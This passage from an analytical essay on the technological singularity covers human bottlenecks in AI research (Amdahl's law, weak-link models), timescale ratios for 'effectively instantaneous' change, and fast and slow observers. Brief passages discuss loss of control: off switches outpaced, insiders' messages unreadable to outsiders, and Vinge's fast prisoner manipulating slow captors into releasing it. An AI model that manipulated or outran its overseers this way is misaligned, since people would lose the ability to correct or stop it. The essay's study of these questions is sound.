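Closure thus affects the power to stop as well as upkeep. The more a system makes for itself, the fewer supplies people can withhold.

### Routes through enhanced humans

Vinge's 1993 essay describes four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might, together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Only the first route would leave people out from the start.

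Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI from nothing, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. He also preferred this route. In the best case he could imagine, humans would become "their own successors". Kurzweil's route also involves changing humans, and The Futurist (2006) introduced his forecast as "a radical evolution of the human species".

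If enhanced people count as humans, these routes are not independent of humans, because enhanced people would do the research and choose its direction. Kurzweil counts even machine intelligence as human.

The independence condition works better if it refers only to unenhanced people. If enhanced people ran the process, it might proceed without labour or direction from anyone unenhanced. Smart's phrase "current biological humanity" suggests this reading, although his 2001 sentence uses it to describe who perceives the change, not who carries it out.

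Smart's timetable suggests that he did not regard enhancement as autonomy. In Chou's notes, technology that amplifies human intelligence is still the main driver of change in the 2040s, though autonomous AI gradually overshadows it, and strong autonomy begins only in 2050. The 2004 conference page is harder to reconcile with this distinction. It says computers will need humans less and less, but also that "the singularity will be us".

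Under Roden's test, enhanced people remain part of the Wide Human while they depend on human society and contribute to it, however intelligent they become. They leave only if their enhancements enable them to live and reproduce outside that society.

### How human work limits speed

Independence in labour directly affects how fast a cycle can become. Let T be the length of the cycle, and let h be the human share, meaning the fraction of that time taken by work that only people do and that nothing else can overlap. If machines do everything else s times as fast, the cycle takes hT + (1 − h)T/s. Dividing the old length by the new one gives the speed-up:

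1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If people take up 10% of a cycle, machines that are ten times as fast speed up the cycle about 5.3-fold, and machines that are a hundred times as fast speed it up about 9.2-fold. The speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, however fast the machines are.

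| Compressing two years of change into | Speed-up needed | Human share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| a month | 24 | about 4% |
| a day | about 730 | about 0.14% |
| a second | about 63 million | about 0.0000016% |

These limits assume the machines take no time. If people keep 2% of the work, the machines have to do the remaining 98% about 45 times as fast to fit two years into a month.

To compress two years of change into a month, all the human work that can't overlap with other work has to fit into that month. If the two years originally contained four half-year cycles, people would have about a week for each. They would have six hours per cycle if the change took a day, and a quarter of a second if it took one second, which is too short for a considered decision.

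Amdahl's law also limits enhanced humans who still think partly with biological brains. Accelerating Change 2004 puts electronic systems at no less than seven million times the speed of biological information processing. But if even 1% of a hybrid's thinking had to pass through a brain at its normal speed, the hybrid would think at most 100 times as fast as before.

A process could become as fast as Smart's definition requires while people still chose its goals, maintained its machines and kept the ability to turn it off, because none of these has to slow the cycle. People can set a goal once and leave it in place for a thousand cycles. Maintenance crews can usually work while the computers are running, and an off switch causes no delay unless someone uses it.

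But an off switch is useful only to someone who notices a problem in time. If two years of change happened in a day, 14 years of change would happen between the weekly meetings of a committee. At that speed, the process could become unstoppable in practice even though nobody had given up any formal power over it.

### How reorganising the work changes the limit

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of human work per cycle, but organisations can change that amount. Suppose a cycle takes 180 days, including 18 days of human review. If review still takes 18 days, the cycle can become at most ten times as fast.

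Some of the review could overlap with the machines' work on the next version. If nine of the 18 days overlap, h falls to 5% and the limit rises to a 20-fold speed-up. This requires more reviewers, because a single team that needs 18 days for each version can't handle a new one every nine days. The machines must also be able to start the next version before the review of the last one is complete.

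More reviewers could also split the remaining nine days of work. This shortens the cycle without reducing the total human work, so a process can speed up a great deal while employing more people than before. At some point, though, the reviewers have to agree on a decision, and adding more of them no longer helps.

The organisation could instead review only every tenth version. The average human time per cycle would then fall from 18 days to 1.8, and the maximum speed-up would rise to a hundredfold. But machines alone would choose what to keep in nine cycles out of ten, so making the process more independent in labour would also make it more independent in direction.

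The human share of the cycle can also rise, because faster machines may produce more results for people to check. That share includes time spent waiting for people as well as the time they spend working. Someone who works 40 hours a week is absent for more than three quarters of the week. If a machine sends a question at six in the evening that takes five minutes to answer, and a person answers it at nine the next morning, the cycle is delayed by 15 hours.

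People can take up a large share of a cycle because the machines have become fast. If people originally take up 4% of a cycle and the machines become 24 times as fast, their share rises to half of the new, much shorter cycle. Under Amdahl's law, the limit on the overall speed-up depends on the human share before the machines became faster.

### Weak links

Economists have made a similar argument about whole economies. In a model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. However productive the machines become, the tasks that improve slowly limit total output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a similar model in 2026.

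Tadepalli applies this model to AI research, with computing power in the place of capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, lies between 0 and 1. If people alone can do a share q of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

L × (1/q)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers working without AI. The formula already allows for reorganisation, because every researcher moves to the tasks that AI can't do. When σ approaches 0, the tasks can't replace one another at all and the limit becomes L/q, which matches Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, and the limit is then much higher.

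| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum output if tasks can't replace one another | Maximum output if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times L | about 370 times L |
| 4% | 25 times L | about 3,800 times L |
| 1% | 100 times L | about 134,000 times L |

The difference arises because a laboratory can use plentiful machine work to make up for scarce human work. For example, it might run many more experiments when people have too little time to choose the best ones.

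If some research duplicates other work, progress speeds up by a smaller factor than output grows. With Jones's exponent λ at 0.5, 370 times the output makes progress only about 19 times as fast. With that much duplication, people could keep about 8% of the tasks and still compress two years of progress into a month. Without duplication they could keep about 29%, compared with 4% under Amdahl's law. These figures all assume unlimited AI labour, and nobody knows whether σ would stay at 0.61 when machines do almost everything.

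The weak-links model also distinguishes being able to work without people from actually doing so. If AI can do every research task, but the available computing power supplies only as much research labour as the human staff, the laboratory will use both and would lose half its output if the people left. If AI can do only 99% of the tasks, the laboratory may get far more of its output from machines, but it would produce nothing if the people left, because nobody would do the last 1%. As with the lunar factory's chips, a small part that is not automated can leave the whole process dependent on people.

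Smart's later definition requires full autonomy, but growth can accelerate without it. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion can occur even though the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero.

### Measuring the human share

AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research, but Tadepalli notes that each company reports different statistics and that there is no agreed measure of how far AI research is automated. The four senses of independence would also need different measurements. Counting the tasks AI can do or the code it writes measures labour, but doesn't show who chose the tasks, who could stop the work or who maintains the computers.

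Such a count can't supply h for Amdahl's law either, because it measures a share of the work and h is a share of calendar time. The two can differ, since people may do much of their work while the machines are busy. The number of times people have to step in is a closer measure of h, but it leaves out how long each interruption lasts. Ten minutes of help takes up less than 3% of a six-hour task, but the human share is much larger if the AI system had to wait overnight for that help.

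To estimate how far human work limits the speed of AI research, laboratories would have to record how long each research cycle waits for a person. They could report these waits alongside the cycle times that Ord wants governments to collect. The records would still leave out the work of building data centres and running power stations, which AI research depends on but which rarely holds up an individual experiment.

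## What "effectively instantaneous" means for a biological observer

A process that no longer depends on people can still be slow enough for them to follow. Whether it is depends on the timescale ratio, which is the time the change takes divided by the time the observer needs to respond. If a river takes a week to flood a town and the town needs a day to evacuate, the ratio is 7 and everyone can leave. If the water arrives within 15 minutes, the ratio is about 0.01, and the flood is effectively instantaneous for the purposes of evacuation.

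A change is effectively instantaneous when it takes so little time relative to the observer's response time that the observer can treat it as a jump from before to after. The change still takes time, and a faster observer could watch it happen. Applying this definition to technology requires choosing the size of the change, the response time and the largest ratio between the two times that still counts as instantaneous, none of which Smart specified.

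### The geological instant

Palaeontologists have worked with a ratio of this kind since 1972, when Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most species hardly change for millions of years and that evolutionary change happens mainly in bursts when a new species branches off. Geologists can call a burst instantaneous even though it may take thousands of years. Gould told the Academy of Achievement that this would seem slow on the scale of human lives, but that it is "a tiny fraction of one percent" of the millions of years of stability that follow.

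If a species lasts five million years and took 5,000 years to branch off, the ratio is 0.1%. Writers often credit Gould with a limit of 1%, which would allow this species 50,000 years. His former students Yacobucci, Schopf and Goldsmith (2025), in *Taking the temperature of punctuated equilibrium on its semicentennial*, put the usual maximum at 1% to 10% of a species' time in the fossil record, and still describe the event as happening almost instantly. At 10%, the branching could take 500,000 years. The 1% limit is therefore a convention, and people who accept the same theory differ about it by a factor of ten.

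Whether a change looks instantaneous also depends on how finely the observer can measure time. Gould's *The Paradox of the Visibly Irrelevant* describes land snails on the Bahamian island of Great Inagua that evolved from one species into another over 10,000 to 20,000 years, probably because newcomers interbred with the local snails. Gould and a colleague had collected all the shells from a single mudflat, the equivalent of one layer of rock, so at first they could not order them by age. Years later the geochemist Glenn Goodfriend dated the shells from chemical changes in their amino acids. Younger shells were closer in shape to the modern species, which showed that the apparent single moment was a slow transition.

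People can easily misjudge how long an "instantaneous" change takes if they assume the wrong timescale. Some critics of punctuated equilibrium think it requires new species to appear in sudden leaps, although the theory needs only ordinary natural selection. Yacobucci and colleagues surveyed 122 people, mostly palaeontologists, and found signs that even specialists may believe the change takes just a few generations. The sample was small and recruited largely through social media and personal contacts, so it can't show how common the mistake is. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with Smart's phrase, because they will probably take "instantaneous" to mean a split second if no timescale is given.

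Gould's geological ratio divides the time a change takes by how long its result lasts, which makes sense for someone who studies the fossils afterwards. Smart needs a somewhat different ratio, because people living through a change don't know how long its result will last, and it matters more to them whether they can respond in time.

A change can also become more sudden relative to its surroundings without getting any faster. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) analyses a mathematical model of a large population in which mutations are rare. The population stays near one state for a long time, then moves rapidly to another when a beneficial mutation takes over. If mutations are rarer, the waits are longer, so each transition takes up a smaller part of the population's history. Similarly, if a parliament took twice as long to pass its laws, the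 timescale ratio of every new technology would halve.

### Reactions that chemists treat as finished

Chemists use the same idea in the quasi-steady-state approximation, which saves them from having to follow very fast reactions in detail. Suppose that substance A slowly turns into B, and B quickly turns into C. If k₁ and k₂ are the rate constants of the two reactions, the amount of B changes at the rate

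dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B.

Because the second reaction is fast, chemists assume B adjusts to A at once. They set dB/dt to zero and get B = (k₁/k₂)A, so they don't have to solve a differential equation for B.

Once the reaction has settled, the approximate value of B is lower than the exact solution by exactly the fraction k₁/k₂. This fraction equals B's average lifetime divided by A's, since a molecule of A lasts 1/k₁ on average and a molecule of B lasts 1/k₂. If A lasts 100 seconds and B lasts one second, the error is 1%. If B lasts 50 seconds instead, the error is 50%, which is too large for the approximation to be useful.

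In this reaction, the timescale ratio measures the error from ignoring how long the change takes. This gives the cut-off a meaning that the geological convention lacks, because a chemist who can tolerate an error of 1% can accept a ratio of 1%. However, the approximation fails at the start, while B is still building up from zero. After one second, B has reached only about 63% of its settled value, so anyone who has to act during the change can't treat it as instantaneous, however small the ratio is.

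### Seven human clocks

A cut-off of 1% is strict enough to give "effectively instantaneous" a clear meaning, but people have many response times. The shortest are those of perception and movement. Pressing a button when a light flashes takes about a quarter of a second.

Conscious thought is slower. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, collects measurements from many human activities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises their finding that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The measure counts only what affects the outcome of the task, so for typing it includes the choice of key but not how hard the typist presses it or whether they blink between letters.

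A person's response time depends on how much information the response contains, as well as on their rate in bits per second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text carries roughly one bit per character, since readers can often guess the next letter, so a 120-word message contains about 600 bits and takes a minute to type. Better equipment may not help much. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of electrodes may end up about as fast as a phone call.

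Deliberation takes longer than the thinking it involves, because people also ask for advice, wait for replies and sleep on a decision. A week is a reasonable figure for a serious decision. An organised response, such as passing a law, may take two years. The European Union's AI Act took more than three, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Under pressure, organisations can be much faster. Developing a vaccine often takes about ten years, but regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested coronavirus vaccine only 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020.

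Some responses require people who have not yet been trained, or even born. A medical specialist trains for ten years or more after leaving school. A human generation takes about 27 years, according to a 2023 study by Richard Wang and colleagues, which used mutations in modern genomes to estimate the average age at which people had children over the last 250,000 years.

Genetic adaptation is the slowest of these responses and the hardest to assign a number. The ability to digest milk as an adult took several thousand years to become common in northern Europe, so 5,000 years is a rough human value. Other species show how much this can vary:

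- Gould reports that guppies from streams full of predators evolved later maturity and longer lives after a biologist moved them to safer water. The males had finished changing within four years, while the females were still changing after 11. If a guppy generation takes about seven months, 11 years is about 19 generations, which would take humans about 500 years.
- In a laboratory experiment that Gould also describes, bacteria grew larger for about 2,000 generations and then nearly stopped changing. In humans, 2,000 generations would take about 54,000 years.
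- Sticklebacks that moved from the sea into fresh water have changed substantially within decades, while a fossil lineage of sticklebacks took thousands of generations. *Inferring the evolution of reproductive isolation* suggests that the modern fish already carried useful genetic variants, which the fossil fish may have lacked.

The table applies the 1% cut-off to all seven clocks. The standard change is two years of technological progress at today's pace, and the last column gives the speed-up needed to fit this progress into the time allowed.

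| Clock | Example of a response | Time needed | 1% of that time | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and reaction | pressing a button after a flash | 0.25 seconds | 2.5 milliseconds | about 25 billion |
| Conscious thought | typing 120 words at 10 bits per second | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds | about 100 million |
| Deliberation | making a serious decision | 1 week | 1 hour 41 minutes | about 10,000 |
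| Organised response | passing a law | 2 years | 7 days | 100 |
| Learning a profession | training a medical specialist | 10 years | 5 weeks | 20 |
| Human generation | from parent to child | 27 years | 14 weeks | about 7 |
| Genetic adaptation | adults becoming able to digest milk | 5,000 years | 50 years | none, since 1/25 of today's pace would do |

All the response times are rounded, and real cases can differ from them several-fold. But the longest is about 600 billion times the shortest, so which response time is used matters far more than its exact value. It also matters more than the cut-off, since raising that from 1% to 10% changes each speed-up only tenfold.

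### Why only the middle clocks are useful

On a geological timescale, the singularity has already happened. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and the Industrial Revolution began about 250 years ago, so the industrial age covers about 0.08% of our species' existence. Gould used an age of about 200,000 years, which gives 0.125%. Either way, a future palaeontologist could call everything from the steam engine to the latest AI system a single geological instant.

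The genetic clock gives a similar result, though less clearly. The industrial age is 5% of 5,000 years, above the cut-off of 1%, but the 50 years since 1976 are exactly 1%. Personal computers, the internet, mobile phones and modern AI all spread in that time. Even if people could adapt genetically in 500 years, like the guppies, the cut-off would be five years, and two years of today's progress would still fit within it. Smart expected the singularity 20 to 140 years after 2001, so he can't have meant a clock by which it had already happened.

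Almost no material change could qualify by the fastest clocks. A robot arm moving at ten metres per second covers 2.5 centimetres in 2.5 milliseconds and six metres in 0.6 seconds, which is not enough to build anything complicated. An explosion can be over in that time, but designing the bomb took years. A computer can switch to a new program within milliseconds, which may look like a jump to its users, but the improvement happened earlier, while someone was writing or training the program.

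This leaves deliberation, organised response, learning a profession and the human generation, which require speed-ups of between about 7 and 10,000 times. Some forecasts fall in this range. Chan and colleagues calculated a scenario in which AI research becomes ten times as fast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar acceleration in technology as a whole. A tenfold speed-up would make the change effectively instantaneous by the generation clock, which requires about sevenfold, but not by the professional clock, which requires 20-fold. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, technology in 2100 would advance about 170 times as fast as in 2026. That would be enough for the two-year law, but a 10,000-fold speed-up would not come until about 2159.

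Smart's writings suggest more than one timescale for judging whether change is "effectively instantaneous". In 2001 Smart referred to "current biological humanity". Humanity as a whole responds mainly through organisations such as governments and companies, so one timescale could be the time they take to respond. In the same essay, he expected that biological humans would be unable to "meaningfully understand" the computer-driven world unless they changed into something beyond human. Understanding a new field could take about as long as learning a profession. Accelerating Change 2004 suggests a timescale of a generation, by contrasting a human animal that is "scarcely different with each new generation" with technology that keeps getting smarter.

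Of these, the organised response fits the 2001 wording best, because one person's reaction is not the perspective of humanity, and a generation is longer than governments need for most decisions. The professional clock is a reasonable alternative if Smart was mainly concerned with understanding. It requires a speed-up of 20 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold by a factor of five. The factor between the two ends of the table is about a hundred billion times as large.

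### A single jump and continuing growth

A cut-off of 1% works well for a change that happens once and then stops, but growth may continue while people are still responding. The number of doublings during a response is the response time divided by the doubling time, or one over the timescale ratio. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, a ratio of 1% would mean that technology doubled about once a week. It would double 100 times before the law passed, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰.

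A ratio of 1% means 100 doublings, which is hardly possible physically, since that many doublings from the level of the human brain would bring a kilogram of matter close to Lloyd's limit on computation. The cycle times discussed earlier might rule out such a pace much sooner. A cut-off of 1% is therefore too strict for continuing growth. A ratio of 10% means ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold advance in technology, which would already leave a law badly out of date by the time it took effect.

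METR's time horizon, one measure of AI, already has a timescale ratio close to 10%. It recently doubled every three to four months. At that rate, it would double six to eight times in two years, growing 64-fold to 256-fold, which gives a ratio between 12% and 17%. However, the time horizon covers only certain kinds of tasks, and most technology improves much more slowly.

At METR's long-run average of 196 days per doubling, AI's time horizon doubled about six times between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 during the negotiations. Lawmakers added such rules before they finished. Although they had fallen behind the technology, they could still see it changing and respond, so the change was not effectively instantaneous for them.

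### Bostrom's three takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a takeoff as the transition from AI with human-level general intelligence to AI that far surpasses humans. He distinguished three speeds of takeoff by what people could do while it was happening.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do, according to Bostrom | Ratio to a two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
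| Slow | decades or centuries | train experts, debate, and create new institutions | 500% or more |
| Moderate | months or years | respond with the systems they already have, but hardly build new ones | about 4% for one month, 150% for three years |
| Fast | minutes, hours or days | almost nothing, and perhaps not even notice | below about 1% |

If a response takes two years and the cut-off is 1% of that time, Smart's condition covers almost exactly the same durations as Bostrom's fast takeoff. With the professional clock, it would also cover moderate takeoffs of up to five weeks, and with the generation clock, those of up to 14 weeks. With the deliberation clock, it would cover only takeoffs of less than an hour and 41 minutes.

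Bostrom's scheme avoids some of the gaps in Smart's definition by specifying which change counts (the step from human-level AI to superintelligence) and linking each duration to a human response. But it covers only AI. If a medical technology made a century of progress in three days, Smart's condition could apply, but Bostrom's would apply only if that progress was also a transition to superintelligence.

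Bostrom also pointed out that the outcome of a fast takeoff would depend on people's preparations. Preparation shortens the response time, which complicates any fixed threshold. American stock exchanges, for example, automatically suspend trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Officials needed months to write this rule, but it takes effect within seconds and gives traders time to think. A fall in prices that would be effectively instantaneous without such a rule can therefore be manageable with one. However, the automatic part of the response does not run at biological speed, and observers who are themselves sped up would experience change on a different timescale.

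### The factor of seven million

In Accelerating Change 2004, Smart's foundation gave one figure for the gap, saying that electronics is at least seven million times faster than biology. It applied the figure to the rate of "electronic evolutionary development", but it compared the speed of light with the speed of nerve signals and of the chemicals that diffuse between nerve cells. Light travels at about 300 million metres per second, and dividing that by seven million gives about 43 metres per second, a plausible speed for a nerve signal.

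The figure is roughly right as a comparison of signal speeds, but the ratio can be lower. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, which makes light only 2.5 million times as fast. The slowest carry them at about one metre per second or less, which makes light at least 300 million times as fast. Electronic signals are also slower than light in empty space. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) gives their speed in computers as around 10⁸ metres per second, about 2.3 million times 43 metres per second.

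The distance that signals travel matters as much as their speed. At 43 metres per second, a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in about 3.5 milliseconds. An electronic signal crosses a three-centimetre chip in about 0.3 nanoseconds, which is about 12 million times quicker. But it needs three microseconds to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, which is only about 1,200 times quicker than the signal crossing the brain.

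A fast signal also doesn't make the whole system fast. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* gives the example of someone whose only sense is touch, and who has to walk to an object to learn anything about it. However fast their nerves are, information about the object can't reach them faster than they can walk. Similarly, a factory run by computers that has to wait for steel is limited by how fast the steel arrives.

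Kurzweil used comparable figures more carefully. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the basic operations of nerve cells are several million times slower than electronic circuits, which limits how quickly a person can take in new information. In an earlier talk for Edge, he gave a factor of ten million but added that the brain compensates with about a hundred trillion connections working at once. By these numbers, a machine ten million times as fast as a nerve cell would still need ten million units working in parallel to match the brain's operations per second, so the ratio of signal speeds does not even give the ratio of computing power.

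Signal speed is a poor guide to how fast electronics improves. Signals in the first computers travelled at around 10⁸ metres per second, as they do today, but computers have since become billions of times as powerful. If signal speed determined the rate of improvement, nineteenth-century telegraph networks would have improved about as fast as modern chips.

A fair comparison would be between two rates of improvement. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The brains of human ancestors grew from roughly 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over about three million years, which is a doubling every 1.9 million years. On this measure, electronics has improved about a million times as fast as the brain evolved, though volume is a poor measure of what a brain can do. This result is within a factor of ten of seven million, but it comes from fossils and transistor counts and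 does not depend on the speed of nerve signals.

Brains improve by learning as well as by evolving, and a young child can learn faster than chips improve. Many children know about 50 words at 18 months and several hundred by their second birthday, so their vocabulary doubles every two or three months during that half-year.

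## What outsiders and insiders would observe

If "effectively instantaneous" depends on how quickly the observer can respond, observers who think at different speeds will describe the same process differently. Hutter compares outsiders, who are ordinary biological people, with insiders, who are software minds in a virtual world. He suggests picturing this world as something like *Second Life*, populated with simulations of scanned human brains. The insiders can design better minds and computers, and the hardware they run on keeps getting faster.

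Hutter assumes that a computer could in principle simulate everything in nature, including human thought. Someone who rejects this may doubt that the insiders would experience anything. But outsiders would see the same events if the software behaved the same way.

### The view from outside

At first, outsiders still take part, because the new computers have to come from real factories. But they contribute less and less because they think too slowly to help, and soon they can only watch machines rearrange matter for reasons they don't understand.

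Hutter expects outsiders to lose track of the insiders in stages. At first, outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind as they watch. If the insiders live a million times as fast as people do, an outsider who replays everything at human speed will spend a year watching the first 32 seconds of recorded events. Later, the recording equipment becomes too slow to capture what happens. Outsiders can then still measure coarse properties, such as the heat the computers give off, but Hutter doubts that they would still connect these with intelligence.

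He supports this with an argument from information theory. An efficient society would compress its data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten them further. Outsiders therefore might not be able to read the insiders' messages. Compression doesn't hide the factories and power stations, though, so outsiders would still know that something was growing.

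The insiders could also slow down to talk to people, but the human brain limits how much they could convey. At the rate of about 10 bits per second mentioned earlier, an hour's briefing contains roughly 7,200 words. At a million-fold speed-up, those words would have to cover the 114 years the insiders had lived through during that hour.

This assumes that the computers become more efficient without taking up more matter. If they spread instead, Hutter expects outsiders to compete with them for resources and lose, which might cut the outsiders' observations short. By contrast, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought in 1998 that most of humanity would hardly notice if a small group advanced beyond view, and that the group would still depend on everyone else for power and supplies.

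### The view from inside

If the whole virtual world speeds up evenly, its inhabitants won't notice unless they can see the outside world. Their clocks, surroundings and thoughts all run faster by the same factor, so crossing a room still takes as many clock ticks and as many thoughts as before. If they could see outsiders, those outsiders would seem to slow down but not to become less intelligent.

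A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a million-fold speed-up a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds.

| Time outside | Time for the insiders |
|---|---|
| a quarter of a second, to press a button | about 3 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 6 months, to make a batch of chips | 500,000 years |

Yudkowsky's series fits infinitely many doublings into four years of outside time, but for the insiders each doubling takes two years. When they have lived through ten doublings, or 20 years, just under four years have passed outside. The day and a half left of the four years contains infinitely many of their years. Plotted against the insiders' own time, the process is therefore an ordinary exponential that never ends, and the mathematical singularity exists only when one plots it against outside time.

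Hutter compares this with a fall into a black hole, where the roles are reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, but a distant observer sees her slow down and never quite disappear. In Hutter's scenario, the insiders have an endless future by their own clocks, which takes only a finite time by clocks outside.

Real insiders would probably notice the acceleration, because not everything they depend on would speed up with them. If they needed new chips from a factory outside, each delivery would seem to them to take longer and longer. Hutter shows that a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think about each observation but receives less information per hour of thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind has more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

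The extra computing power could also be used to create more insiders. Individuals would think no faster, but a larger population might produce more inventions per year. Hutter leaves open whether the society as a whole would become more intelligent. Ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but involving more individuals doesn't reliably improve decisions.

He concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone observing it. This follows most clearly in the extreme cases, which he calls caricatures. But in a society with both fast and slow insiders, the slow ones could watch the fast ones pull away.

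### Speed without understanding

Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's series a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, because a new generation could be faster but no cleverer, or cleverer but just as slow to design its successor.

Chalmers also combines gains in speed and intelligence. Suppose that every two subjective years, the machines produce successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, or just under four calendar years, they are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. An outsider would therefore notice the speed long before the intelligence. In the idealised series, both pass every finite level within four calendar years.

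Chalmers takes the core meaning of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion. Smart's 2001 definition requires speed and doesn't mention intelligence, so the same events can count as a singularity under one definition but not the other.

| What changes | What insiders notice | What outsiders notice | Singularity for Chalmers? | Singularity under Smart's 2001 sentence? |
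|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole virtual world speeds up | nothing, unless they can see outside | events become too fast to follow | no | yes, if the insiders' technology counts |
| Each generation is cleverer but no faster | cleverer successors | cleverer machines, at a pace they can follow | yes | no |
| Both | cleverer successors | events become too fast to follow | yes | yes |

To show why speed and intelligence differ, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At a million-fold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and presumably nobody would expect human insight to result. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He thought the best guesses about the time after the singularity would come from considering "strong superhumanity", which involves more than faster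 thinking.

The example shows that speed doesn't necessarily bring understanding, but speed could still help a mind that can already do science. A human-level researcher with 114 years for every hour of outside time could make great progress on problems that need only thought.

A merely fast mind could also be dangerous. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely find some "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to release. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the captors' time. (Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.)

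Whether intelligence explodes can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter gives the example of a chess program that approaches perfect play. If perfect play scores 1, the program might score 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. Converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) gives 10, 100 and 1,000, and these scores grow without limit as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, so he doesn't think this mathematical singularity would be a real intelligence explosion.

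### Kurzweil's enhanced observers

Kurzweil adds a third observer, a human who becomes faster and more intelligent along with the technology. In *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that growth rates will stay finite but will seem to "rupture the fabric of human history". He says this is how it will look to "unenhanced biological humanity", which is very close to Smart's wording. In a Kurzweil Library Q&A about the book, he says the singularity begins when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

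He thinks enhanced people would keep up. He imagines scientists who are a million times as intelligent as today's and work a million times as fast, and calculates that they would make a century of progress in an hour. But a million hours is about 114 years, so the increase in speed alone accounts for his figure.

In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, the novelist Cory Doctorow quotes Kurzweil as saying the singularity will be "gradual, smooth". Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology in many small steps, beginning with microscopic robots that kill germs, followed by ones that improve memory. Someone who took every step would never experience a break, but a person who refused the first enhancements and accepted a later one might experience a very large break.

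Hutter doubts that a biological brain can keep up in this way. Its capacity is fixed, so only the artificial part of an enhanced person can keep growing, and the biological part eventually becomes superfluous. He describes this as a gradual way of becoming an insider. Kurzweil largely agrees about the facts, since he expects human thought to be mostly non-biological from the 2030s. They differ mainly over whether the result is still a human keeping pace or a machine that used to be human.

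Vinge (2005) was more cautious and thought that amplifying human intelligence might help researchers keep up as the singularity approached. This could give people some control over the transition, even if it did not slow it down.

### A horizon or a gap between two groups

Smart's definition may describe more than a gap between fast and slow minds, even though outsiders, insiders and enhanced people would all describe the process differently. A fact can depend on the observer and still be objective. The horizon, for example, is about 4.7 kilometres away for someone whose eyes are 1.7 metres above the sea, and about 36 kilometres away from a cliff 100 metres high. Nothing special happens to the water at either distance, yet anyone who knows the observer's height can calculate where the horizon is.

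Smart's condition works the same way. Once the change and the observer's response time are fixed, the ratio of their timescales is a fact that people who disagree can measure. An insider who sees steady progress and an outsider who sees a jump don't contradict each other.

The word "current" in Smart's phrase "current biological humanity" fixes the standard at people as they were when he wrote. Without that word, the ratio could fall because the observers had changed rather than the technology. If everyone began to think a thousand times more slowly, existing technology might seem to change instantly. The fixed standard also means that a singularity in Smart's sense would still have happened even if everyone had enhanced themselves in time to follow it.

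A technological gap between two groups isn't enough to meet the definition either. When an industrial society first reached isolated hunter-gatherers, steamships and rifles must have appeared very suddenly to them, but people had developed these things over generations, and the whole process depended on human work. Smart's other conditions, that the change be self-catalysing and human-independent, exclude such cases because they don't depend on who is watching.

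Kurzweil compares the singularity to a different horizon, the event horizon of a black hole. An outsider can hardly see past it, although density there isn't infinite. The horizon at sea is the better comparison for Smart's definition, because the point at which change becomes too fast to follow moves when the observer gets faster. An event horizon blocks the view for everyone outside, however good their telescopes. The futurist Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in 1998, when he proposed calling the singularity a "concept horizon" because a horizon implies an observer and keeps moving away.

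### Following events and predicting them

Vinge wrote in 1993 that at the singularity "our old models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall across the future". Smart rejected the idea that events beyond the singularity must be incomprehensible. The dispute is easier to judge if one distinguishes following events in detail from predicting their general outcome.

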